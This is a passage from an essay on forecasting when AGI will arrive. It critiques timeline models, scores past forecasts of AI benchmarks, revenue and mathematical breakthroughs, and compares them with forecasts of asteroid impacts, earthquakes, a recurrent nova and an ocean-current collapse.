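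This assumption has a large effect. Suppose AI can now complete one-hour tasks, and the first doubling takes 5 months. If each later doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the doublings become so short that infinitely many of them fit into 50 months:

| Time horizon needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 working year (2,000 hours) | 55 months | 34 months |
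| 100 working years (200,000 hours) | 88 months | 42 months |
| Infinite | Never | 50 months |

On the schedule where each doubling of AI's time horizon takes less time than the last, AI will pass any level within 50 months, so the forecast date barely depends on the time horizon a superhuman coder requires. This makes the date look much more certain than it is, because the apparent certainty comes from the choice of curve.

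In reply, the authors withdrew one of their arguments for superexponential growth, which concerned the difference between AI companies' public and internal models. They apologised for publicising a graph that did not closely match the typical path in their simulations. They also liked titotal's analysis of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Their forecast of when AI would reach top scores on RE-Bench did not fit the progress they expected in time horizons, and they agreed that perhaps they should not have used it. They awarded titotal $500 for finding these problems.

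The authors kept the idea of superexponential growth. In August 2026, they wrote that people still strongly disagreed about it and that this disagreement could lead to vastly different predictions. Partly for this reason, they began to prefer speed-up, which they think depends less on the shape of the curve.

Halstead and Lifland allowed for mistakes in the model by moving some probability to later dates, but the next major surprise was that AI was speeding up research more than the model predicted. A forecaster who widens a range to allow for unknown errors should therefore widen it at the early end too, unless they have reason to think the errors mostly make the forecast too early.

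### Two older estimates that start elsewhere

Before AI had measurably sped up research, forecasters had to start from other evidence. Two earlier estimates show how much the starting point matters. One, by Tom Davidson, treats AI research as a long series of failed attempts at AGI. The other multiplies the probabilities of all the steps its authors think transformative AGI requires.

Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year this person learns only how much effort went into AI and whether AGI has arrived. In the simplest version of the calculation, each calendar year is one attempt. If the chance of success in the first year was 1/N, and n years have passed without AGI, then:

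```
chance of AGI in the next m years  =  m / (n + m + N − 1)
```

With N = 2, the chance of success in the first year would have been 50%, and the chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036 would be 16/81, or 20%. Davidson considered this starting chance too high to be plausible and, by comparing AGI with other ambitious technologies, arrived at a central value of N = 300, which gives 16/379, or 4%. Counting growth in computing power as the attempts gives a higher chance, 15%, because computing power was growing so fast that a few years would contain many attempts. Davidson's weighted average of several versions, with a 10% initial weight on AGI being impossible, was about 8% by 2036. Other inputs that Davidson found plausible gave 1% to 18%.

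The past failures have surprisingly little effect on the result. With N = 300, the chance of AGI within 16 years would have been 5% at the start of AI research, and 64 years of failure reduced it only to 4%. Someone who thought in 2020 that the chance was far lower needed a reason other than those failures.

The main objection is that the calculation doesn't account for how capable AI has become. Davidson left this out deliberately, to find a starting point that forecasters could adjust for other evidence. But by 2026 the omitted evidence was far more informative than the number of years without AGI. With N = 300, six more years without AGI lower the chance of arrival by 2036 from 4.2% to 2.6%, regardless of how much AI improved in those years.

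Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, start from the obstacles instead. They estimate the chance that AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour by 2043. They list ten conditions and estimate the chance of each one on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

| Condition | Chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
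| AI learns faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |
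| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

The judges of the essay contest that they entered gave AGI by 2043 a chance of about 10% to 45%.

Small changes to every row change the result a lot. If the ten conditions have an average (geometric mean) chance of 58%, the chance of meeting all of them is 0.4%, but it rises to 10% with an average of 79% and to 50% with an average of 93%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to produce a low number, but argue that their list is fair because they assumed no particular route to AGI and adjusted each estimate for the earlier conditions.

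Critics objected that success in one area can make up for failure in another. Suppose a project depends on the total of five independent scores, each equally likely to be above or below average. The total has a 50% chance of being above average, but there is only about a 3% chance that all five scores are. Similarly, very efficient algorithms could make up for expensive chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allow for this in their estimate of running costs by including some chance that AGI needs far less computing power than the human brain. Multiplying the probabilities is valid if each one fully accounts for the earlier conditions being met, so the dispute is about whether they raised the later estimates enough. For example, designing cheap robots might be much easier once AI that learns faster than humans exists.

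Little of the gap between the two estimates comes from Davidson's definition of AGI, which covers only cognitive work. Removing the condition about robots raises the 0.4% estimate to 0.7%. Removing the conditions about chip production and derailments as well raises it to 3.8%, which is less than half of Davidson's central figure even though the estimate allows seven more years.

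## How past AI forecasts and their ranges have scored

Nobody can check a forecast of AGI's arrival date until AGI arrives. But the people who make these forecasts have also predicted benchmark scores, company revenue and mathematical discoveries, and the dates for many of those predictions have now passed.

### Scoring a range

The simplest test of a forecaster's ranges is *interval coverage*, the share of the ranges that contain the truth. A calibrated forecaster's 80% intervals contain it 80% of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts, because even a calibrated forecaster who gives five 80% intervals with independent errors has a 26% chance of missing at least twice.

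Coverage is also easy to game. Someone predicting five benchmark scores could give four ranges of 0–100% and one extremely narrow range, and would probably get exactly 80% coverage without knowing anything about AI.

A *proper scoring rule* prevents this, because forecasters get the best score on average by stating what they really believe. One such rule for yes-or-no questions is the *Brier score*. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect these scores:

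```
Says 70%:   0.7 × (0.70 − 1)²  +  0.3 × (0.70 − 0)²  =  0.21
Says 95%:   0.7 × (0.95 − 1)²  +  0.3 × (0.95 − 0)²  =  0.27
```

A similar rule applies to ranges. The score for an 80% interval is its width plus ten times the distance by which the truth falls outside it. Suppose one forecaster expects a benchmark result of 20–50% and another expects 10–95%. If the actual result is 40%, the narrow range scores 30 and the wide one scores 85. If the result is 94%, the narrow range scores 30 + 10 × 44, or 470, and the wide one still scores 85.

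### Forecasts of 2025

Epoch AI scored 421 people's forecasts of the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most of the forecasters had heard about the survey from its organiser, the AI Digest, on X or in a newsletter. They expected rapid progress, and half thought high-level machine intelligence would arrive by 2030.

| Measure | Value at time of survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, where 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
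| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

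The benchmark forecasts were good. Two were almost exact, one overestimated progress and two underestimated it. The revenue forecast was only about half the true figure, partly because the survey's starting value was out of date. OpenAI and Anthropic alone were at about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, which is still below the true figure.

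The FrontierMath forecast looks accurate partly because of when people answered. While the survey was open, OpenAI reported that its o3 model had scored 24%. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, that was higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement, so their forecast was a year too slow. The announcement was enough to correct this error, as people who answered after it gave much higher numbers.

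The survey also asked how likely OpenAI was to raise its rating of the risk from its models in several areas. The median answers were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, for an average of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to show that the forecasters had no skill, but their benchmark forecasts scored much better.

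### Todd's review of 18 months

In Todd's October 2026 review, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress more than AI experts did, while company leaders expected it slightly too soon. Todd suggests that someone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

Todd also scored five forecasts of his own, which he had made as a member of LEAP's panel:

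| Question | Todd's forecast | Progress by October 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 | Too slow |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 | Too slow |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | 6 hours by the end of 2026, with a range of about 5–9 | On track, in Todd's view | Inside the range |
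| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% at the end of 2025 | Inside the range for 2025 |
| Revenue of the leading AI companies | $225 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July for OpenAI and Anthropic | Inside the range, perhaps too high |

If these were 80% intervals, two misses out of five would not be surprising, but the size of the misses is more worrying. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel, expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% in 2030, but they had already reached 94% more than three years before then.

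Two of the three successes are provisional because those questions do not close until the end of December 2026. Any early review makes cautious forecasters look worse than bold ones. Because a record score can only rise, a forecast can prove too slow before its deadline, but it cannot be confirmed as too fast until the deadline passes. Epoch AI waited until 2025 was over and found more balanced benchmark errors, although it scored different people over a different period.

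Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts were too slow. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the faster trend and the older one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. Progress that raises a score from 2% to 4% would raise a score of 10% to 20%, not 12%. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and says his forecasts were more accurate after that.

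Other forecasters still underestimated AI progress in 2026. In LEAP's eighth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the longest time horizon that any AI would reach by the end of the year at an 80% success rate. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts' median would be right only if the record grew by about 10% in the rest of the year. One more doubling would take it to over six hours, close to Todd's forecast.

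### The mathematics forecasts that failed

The largest miss came from AI researchers. According to Todd, their median estimate in the 2024 AI Impacts survey was that AI would not solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, until about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each.

AI solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, 21 months after the December 2024 survey. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a proof that the equations for fluid flow can break down. Even if the fluid starts at rest and the force on it is smooth, its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem at once and found the solution 88 hours after the first agents started. A version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check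 every step of a proof, took another 17 hours.

OpenAI released results on 372 more open problems in October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of them as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. By then, three proofs had been withdrawn and 14 had needed repairs. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it produced a result on roughly one in eleven.

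The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 question about prime numbers and another Millennium problem, followed on 20 November. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it with the company's internal Claude models. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that dozens of people compiled it within a day and that several independent programs checked it.

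Three months earlier, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) had described a failed attempt by Claude at the same problem. Someone who concluded from that failure that the proof was decades away would have been badly wrong.

A median of 2054 still leaves some chance of success by 2026. A researcher with a median wait of 30 years and a constant hazard rate would give a 4% chance of success within 21 months. A surprise of that size is less troubling for one researcher than for most of the field at once, which is what happened here.

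The deadline also affects how bad a forecast looks. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027. The Brier score is 0.16 for the experts' forecast and 0.86 for Todd's. But the experts' forecast covered 13 more years, and someone could give 60% by 2040 while thinking a solution by 2027 very unlikely. Each question tests a forecaster's probability for only one date, so a good score on a distant deadline can hide a large error at other dates.

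Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict this kind of progress. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit, but so many people make bold predictions about AI that some will be right by luck.

### The pace of AI 2027

The *AI 2027* team grades its scenario with a *pace of progress*, which is 1 if events are on schedule and 0.5 if they take twice as long. For example, the scenario has AI companies reaching valuations of $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after its publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, about six months after publication, so on this simple measure the pace was roughly a third.

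In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that overall progress was at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. Scores on SWE-bench Verified had risen by only 2.5 of the 13 percentage points that the scenario predicted by mid-2025. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, at about $20 billion a year compared with the predicted $18 billion. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

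The grade depends partly on the graders' choices. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 58–66% when they averaged by category of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they consider this a worse measure. Time horizons grew at 104% of the pace in a central run of their 2025 model, but at 66% of the pace in their published graph, which contained an error. Lifland and Kokotajlo were also grading their own forecasts, although their main figure is less flattering than the alternatives.

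With later data, the estimate of AI progress rose to about 75% of the scenario's pace in a July note, and Todd cites 70–90% from the group's August update. By September, Anthropic's revenue was around $65 billion a year, compared with $38 billion for the largest AI company in the scenario.

If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, instead of happening within 2027. With the slowdown that Lifland and Kokotajlo expected in computing power and staffing, it would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030. At 70–90% of the scenario's pace, without that adjustment, it would begin between March and October 2027.

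Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts were later than the scenario, so a pace below 100% does not mean that their forecasts were too early. If the scenario's AGI arrives in mid-2027, that is 27 months after publication. Kokotajlo's median at the time was 2028, about 39 months away, which implies a pace of 69% (27/39). Lifland's was 2031, which implies 36%. Progress so far has been close to what Kokotajlo's median required and much faster than Lifland's did. This comparison assumes a steady pace, but METR's November estimate of how much AI is speeding up research suggests that the pace has increased since.

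### What the scores mean for AGI dates

Most forecasters, apart from company leaders and *AI 2027*, underestimated how quickly AI's capabilities would improve. They were better at predicting its wider effects. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now, though the respondents in Epoch AI's study overestimated public concern.

Predicting little change in the economy is fairly easy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that individual forecasters could not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. A no-change rule would have done badly on AI benchmarks. For example, it would have predicted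 a FrontierMath score of 2% at the end of 2025.

These results are a reason to expect earlier dates for milestones that depend only on what AI can do, such as matching top experts at cognitive tasks. They are much weaker evidence about milestones that require AI to transform the economy. The evidence on capabilities is strongest in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check AI's attempts.

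These forecasts also provide fewer independent tests than there seem to be. If five forecasts are unbiased and their errors are independent, the chance that all five underestimate progress is 1 in 32, but it rises to 1 in 2 if one cause drives all five errors. The faster trend since 2024 could explain most of the early misses, and Epoch AI notes that scores on its five benchmarks tend to rise together. Counting every benchmark as a separate failure would therefore make someone too sure that forecasters always underestimate progress.

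The misses of 2026 are harder to explain this way. By April, LEAP's panellists had seen more than a year of the faster trend, yet actual progress nearly overtook their December forecasts within weeks. The modellers who raised their estimates over the summer were too slow again in November. These misses suggest that forecasters habitually underestimate progress, although Todd's improvement shows that they can correct this.

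Readers should also avoid correcting for the same surprise twice. An AGI date from a December 2024 survey doesn't reflect later AI progress, so it needs a large adjustment. A forecast from late November 2026 already reflects the mathematics results and METR's estimate. Moving its date earlier because forecasters underestimated progress in 2025 makes sense only if the forecaster still has the same bias.

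A good record of forecasting benchmark scores also doesn't show who is right about when AGI will arrive. In Epoch AI's study, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. For instance, Ege Erdil has argued for long timelines because he considers benchmarks a poor guide to how close AGI is. He could predict every score correctly and still disagree with Kokotajlo by a decade.

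Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses, and there is still no agreement on whether any forecast of AGI's date was right. Some people say AGI is already here, which would make every forecast of a later date wrong, but others disagree that it has arrived.

Scoring forecasts for dates that have passed without AGI helps only a little in telling forecasters apart. Someone who gave a 10% chance of AGI by such a date and someone who gave 1% both get excellent Brier scores, 0.01 and 0.0001 respectively.

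## Comparison with natural events: earthquakes, asteroids, novae and climate tipping points

Nobody can yet check a forecast of AGI's arrival date against the outcome. Scientists have published forecast dates and ranges for several natural events, and some of those dates have passed, so we can check those forecasts. The four cases below differ in how often the event has happened before, how well scientists understand its cause, and whether a measurement could resolve the uncertainty.

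| Event | Past examples | Cause | Measurement that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting Earth | Many tracked orbits | Understood precisely | The asteroid's position in the sky |
| Earthquake at Parkfield, California | Six before the 1985 forecast | Understood in outline | None found |
| Eruption of the star T Coronae Borealis | Two certain, two probable | Understood well | Possible in principle, but too hard at present |
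| Collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation | None since measurements began | Partly disputed | None with present data |
| AGI | None | Disputed | None agreed |

### An asteroid that more data ruled out

Astronomers first reported 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 40 to 90 metres across, on 27 December 2024. They soon gave it a small chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032. They knew its orbit well enough to predict when it would pass Earth, but not how close it would come.

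The estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in 2032 rose for weeks. Smithsonian Magazine's *Astronomers Raise Odds of Asteroid Impact in 2032 to 2.3 Percent* reported that it went from 1 in 63 to 1 in 53 and then 1 in 43. It reached 3.1% on 18 February 2025, the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger, and fell to 1.5% the next day, according to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025). Astronomy's *Asteroid 2024 YR4's odds of hitting Earth in 2032* put it at 0.28% a day later, and NASA soon ruled out any significant threat.

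ESA, the European Space Agency, had explained during the rise that it was an expected result of better data. Astronomers calculate a region of space that should contain the asteroid on the day. As they narrow that region, Earth fills a larger share of it for as long as Earth remains inside. A simplified version treats the region as a line and Earth as a segment 13,000 km long:

```
Length of region    Earth inside?    Chance of impact
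1,300,000 km        yes              1%
  650,000 km        yes              2%
  433,000 km        yes              3%
  200,000 km        no               0%
```

The chance of impact can therefore rise several times before it collapses, even if the asteroid was always going to miss. (The real region has soft edges, so the figure fell over several days instead of all at once.)

Even so, astronomers should have expected the chance to stay the same on average. When they halve a region that gives a 1% chance, Earth is about equally likely to be in the half they keep, which raises the chance to 2%, or in the half they discard, which lowers it to zero. The average is still 1%. If the estimates are calibrated, at most a third of the asteroids that start at 1% will ever reach 3%, and 97% of those will still miss.

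Almost all of this uncertainty was ignorance. Gravity had already determined the asteroid's path, and more observations of the same kind were enough to reveal it. But NASA expected the asteroid to be too faint to observe from April 2025 until about June 2028, so if the estimated chance of impact had still been 3% in April, it could have stayed there for three years.

AGI forecasts can move in the same way. A run of revisions in one direction does not by itself show that forecasters are biased, since a calibrated estimate that is equally likely to double or fall to zero at each revision has a 1 in 8 chance of doubling three times in a row. The run is also not a reason to expect another revision in the same direction. Someone who can already tell that next year's forecast will be earlier should move their forecast now.

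Astronomers can settle whether an asteroid will hit Earth by observing it further, but forecasters have no comparable way to settle when AGI will arrive. When NASA estimated the chance of an impact at 3.1%, ESA estimated it at 2.8%. In *An asteroid’s chances of hitting Earth keep shifting*, Strickland attributes the gap to different tools. Both agencies used the same well-tested physics. AGI forecasters disagree about which model describes AI progress, so they can still disagree widely after a new measurement. After METR's November estimate, for example, Tom Davidson was still less confident than the AI Futures Project that progress would keep accelerating.

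### The Parkfield earthquake

Parkfield is a small town on the San Andreas fault in central California. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, an average of 22 years apart. In *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment* (1985), Bakun and Lindh forecast that the next one would come around 1988, with a 95% chance that it would happen before 1993. The US Geological Survey describes the forecast as unusually precise and confident. A national panel of experts endorsed it, and scientists installed instruments around the town to record the build-up to the earthquake.

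The earthquake came in September 2004, more than eleven years after the forecast window closed. CISN, a network that monitors earthquakes in California, concludes that the timing part of the forecast clearly failed. Bakun and Lindh were right about the place and the approximate magnitude.

The actual gaps between the six earthquakes were 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years. Bakun and Lindh put the interval at 22 years, give or take 3. That margin is close to the uncertainty in the average of the five gaps, which is 3.2 years, but the standard deviation of the gaps themselves is 7.2 years. The table below compares their forecast with two simple alternatives, both starting from the fact that no earthquake had come by the beginning of 1985:

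| Assumption | Chance of a quake in 1985–1992 | Chance of a quake in 1985–2014 | Chance of waiting until September 2004 or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakun and Lindh's forecast | 95% | – | – |
| Normal curve fitted to all five gaps | 62% | Over 99% | 2% |
| Constant hazard with the same mean | 31% | 75% | 40% |

Using the full spread of the gaps between earthquakes is alone enough to lower the probability from 95% to 62%. If earthquakes at Parkfield come at random, the probability was only 31% and the long wait was unremarkable. The seismologist Steven Ward reached almost the same figure, 32%, in late 1992. According to the Los Angeles Times (1993), Ward warned that a series of fewer than about ten events tends to look more regular than it is. There may also have been a selection effect, because a fault with an obviously irregular record would have been a less attractive place for a prediction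 experiment.

*The earthquake prediction experiment at Parkfield, California* (1994), a review published a year after the deadline, described the studies behind the 95% figure as over-simplified. It also describes an alert in October 1992 that gave a 37% chance of the expected earthquake within 72 hours. The earthquake did not come, but at 37% that was the more likely outcome. The 2004 earthquake was more discouraging, because the instruments were still running and recorded no significant warning signs in ground movement, small earthquakes or magnetic fields.

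The uncertainty at Parkfield can be classed as chance or ignorance, depending on the model, as in the National Academies' comparison of random earthquakes with earthquakes from particular faults. Someone might in principle have learned how much stress the fault was under in 1985. But nobody has found a measurement that shows when a fault is about to slip, so forecasters have to treat much of the timing as chance.

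Seismologists now usually forecast the probability of an earthquake over a long period instead of predicting its date. For example, official forecasts for the San Francisco Bay region give the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more on each major fault between 2014 and 2043. Thirty years is a useful period for people who design buildings, and the probability depends less on the model than it does over a shorter period. In the table, the chance of no earthquake within eight years is 38% under one assumption and 69% under the other, a gap of 31 points. Over thirty years the gap is 25 points, and an earthquake is likely under both assumptions.

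After the earthquake, Bakun and 18 colleagues recommended working on better predictions of where damaging shaking will occur and how strong it will be (*Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake*, 2005). Those predictions are useful no matter when the earthquake comes.

AGI forecasters have even less evidence than Bakun and Lindh, who had five gaps between earthquakes to average. Their 95% range for the next earthquake was still far too narrow, because it assumed a regular cycle and didn't allow for the chance that this assumption was wrong. AGI models have the same weakness when they vary their inputs but not their equations.

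Thirty-year probabilities would be less useful for AGI than for earthquakes. Earthquake hazard changes slowly, so an old estimate stays roughly valid, whereas the computing power and labour going into AI change a great deal within a few years. Many decisions about AGI also depend on whether it arrives in three years or fifteen, which a thirty-year probability does not distinguish.

### A star that has outlasted its forecasts

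T Coronae Borealis, or T CrB, is a pair of stars about 3,000 light years away. One is a white dwarf, the dense remnant of a dead star, and it pulls gas from its companion, a red giant. When enough gas has piled up, the gas explodes in a *nova* visible to the naked eye. Astronomers observed eruptions in 1866 and 1946. Schaefer (2023), in *The recurrent nova T CrB had prior eruptions observed near December 1787*, also found records of probable eruptions in 1217 and 1787.

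Adding 80 years to 1946 gives 2026, but astronomers hoped to make a better forecast by watching the star. It had brightened about ten years before the 1946 eruption and then dimmed sharply in the final months. It brightened again in 2015 and dimmed in 2023.

| Forecast made | Based on | Predicted date | How late by 15 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Brightening | August 2023 ± 12 months | 3.3 times the margin |
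| March 2023 | Brightening, with a longer record | Mid-2025 ± 16 months | 1.1 times the margin |
| June 2023 | Dimming | May 2024 ± 4 months | 8.2 times the margin |
| July 2026 | Estimated changes in the time between eruptions | 26 February 2027 ± 33 days | Not yet due |

Schaefer made the first three forecasts, and the March 2023 one comes from *The B & V Light Curves for Recurrent Nova T CrB*. The last is from *The Recurrent Nova TCrB* (2026). T CrB had still not erupted by 15 November 2026, according to *Why hasn't the 'Blaze Star' exploded yet?* (Wood, 2026).

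Schaefer expected the dimming to improve the forecast, and it cut the margin of error from 16 months to 4, but the new date turned out to be much less accurate than the old one. The new forecast relied on a pattern that had been clearly seen before only one eruption, in 1946. *Is the symbiotic recurrent nova T CrB late?* (2025) compared the two episodes and found that the 2023 dimming differed from the earlier one and did not reliably predict the timing.

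Other dates in the news had a weaker basis. KBAR, a radio station carrying an ABC News report, lists 27 March 2025, 10 November 2025, 25 June 2026 and 8 February 2027. The dates are about 228 days apart, the time the two stars take to orbit each other. Past eruptions were separated by nearly whole numbers of orbits, but nobody knows of a reason the orbit would trigger one. The pattern gives a new date every seven and a half months, even after earlier dates have failed. It was still the basis for headlines in June 2026, such as Wood's *A 'new' star could finally appear in the night sky this week*.

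Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When will T Coronae Borealis next erupt as a nova?*, instead calculated probabilities from past intervals between eruptions. They fitted a normal curve to intervals of 81.4, 78.4 and 79.8 years, and accounted for the star not having erupted by 11 July 2026. This gave a 30% chance of an eruption in the rest of 2026 and a 57% chance within a year. When they left out one interval at a time, the one-year probability ranged from 40% to 91%. They stress that these are not physical predictions.

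Even this range is probably too narrow. The 81.4-year interval is the 570 years between 1217 and 1787 divided by seven, assuming that six eruptions in between went unrecorded. An average of seven intervals varies less than a single interval, so including it makes the star look more regular. Other novae that erupt repeatedly are irregular. Schaefer's March 2023 paper lists three whose longest gaps between eruptions are 2.1, 2.9 and 3.7 times their shortest. Pei and colleagues cite an estimate that the scatter around T CrB's 80-year cycle is at least 10 years. Replacing their standard deviation of 1.5 years with 10 lowers the estimated chance of an eruption within a year from 57% to 8%.

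They also tried a physical argument. The star's recent bright period was shorter and fainter than the one before 1946, which suggests that less gas has reached the white dwarf. Making up the shortfall would take about 5 years if gas kept arriving at the rate of the bright period, 9.5 years at an intermediate rate, and 138 years at the rate of the quiet periods. By this argument, the eruption will not come before about May 2029. But the star began to fade again in 2026, and if this fading is the true equivalent of the dimming before 1946, they consider an eruption around December 2026 plausible.

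Most of this uncertainty comes from ignorance. Schaefer told Wood that astronomers cannot accurately measure how fast gas is falling onto the white dwarf or how much gas it takes to set off the explosion. The future flow of gas may also vary in ways that look random.

AGI forecasters have a similar problem, since they can watch AI improve but don't know what level it has to reach. In both cases, the hazard rate rises as gas or computing power accumulates, because the event should be closer. But the absence of the event is also evidence that the threshold is higher than people thought. Pei and colleagues' normal curve includes only the rising hazard, and they use their estimate of the missing gas to try to explain the delay.

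Schaefer says everyone is very confident that the nova T CrB will erupt soon, because it has erupted before and the cause is well understood. Forecasters who think current methods will lead to AGI have no such precedent, so they have less reason to be confident.

### A date for the collapse of an ocean current

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) is a system of currents that carries warm surface water north and cold deep water south, which helps keep western Europe mild. In many climate models, enough fresh water entering the North Atlantic makes the AMOC *tip*, or switch abruptly to a much weaker state. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged an AMOC collapse this century very unlikely, with medium confidence.

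In *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023) used past observations to estimate when the collapse would happen. They originally estimated 2057, with a 95% range of 2025 to 2095, according to *Probability Estimates of a 21st Century AMOC Collapse* (2024).

Their method relies on the fact that a system close to tipping recovers more slowly from disturbances. A ball in a bowl behaves this way if someone gradually flattens the bowl, since each nudge pushes the ball further and it takes longer to roll back. In a temperature record, the same change appears as larger swings and as a stronger resemblance between one month and the next. Scientists have measured the AMOC continuously only since 2004, so Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used sea surface temperatures from 1870 to 2020 as an indirect measure, or *fingerprint*. They took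 the temperature of a region of the North Atlantic and subtracted twice the global average to remove the effect of global warming. Then they fitted this model:

```
dX    =  −[A(X − m)² + λ] dt  +  σ dB
λ(t)  =  λ0 × [1 − (t − 1924) / (tc − 1924)]
```

X is the fingerprint, A and m are constants, and σ dB stands for random disturbances. The AMOC's present state is stable only while λ is negative. The model holds λ at its starting value, λ0, until 1924 and then raises it linearly towards zero. The forecast is tc, the date when λ reaches zero.

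Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen calculated their 95% range by simulating 1,000 records from the fitted model and estimating the date again from each. The range therefore shows how much chance could have shifted the estimate if the model is right. They acknowledged that the uncertainty is larger if other mechanisms are at work. But an announcement on Scimex, *The Atlantic Ocean current could collapse by 2050*, said that the AMOC could shut down "as early as 2025, and no later than 2095", which presented the 95% range as firm limits.

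Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen have since corrected a small error in their code, which moved their estimate to 2065, with a range of 2037 to 2109 (*Author Correction*, 2025). The choice of fingerprint changes the estimate far more. If they subtract the global average once, as earlier researchers did, instead of twice, the estimate becomes 2123, with a range of 2075 to 2288.

### The case against predicting a tipping date

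Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, argue that extending historical data in this way cannot give a reliable date. They first test the assumption that the system will tip at all. They simulated 10,000 records from a system that cannot tip but whose disturbances become more persistent over time. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's method still gave a tipping date for every record. Of two other methods, one gave a date for about three-quarters of them and the other for about half.

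Next, they simulated systems that do tip but differ slightly from the model. The estimated date was too early when the disturbances were persistent, and also when the simulated system was a standard simplified model of the AMOC. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen had taken their model's close fit to the real data as support for it, but checking the fit would not have revealed the bias, because the model fitted the simplified AMOC about equally well.

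The method also assumes that the pressure on the AMOC will keep growing at a constant rate. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen pointed out that the logarithm of atmospheric carbon dioxide has risen almost linearly. Ben-Yami and colleagues reply that this would continue only in an extreme scenario with no climate policy and rapidly growing use of fossil fuels. Future emissions depend on human decisions, which can't be inferred from temperature records.

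Their remaining objections concern the data. The link between North Atlantic temperatures and the AMOC changes over time, and the region might have a tipping point of its own. Early temperature records are also patchy, and researchers fill the gaps by methods that can distort the size of the swings. In the dataset that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used, at least part of the increase in variance is artificial. Ben-Yami and colleagues applied the same method to other reasonable choices of data:

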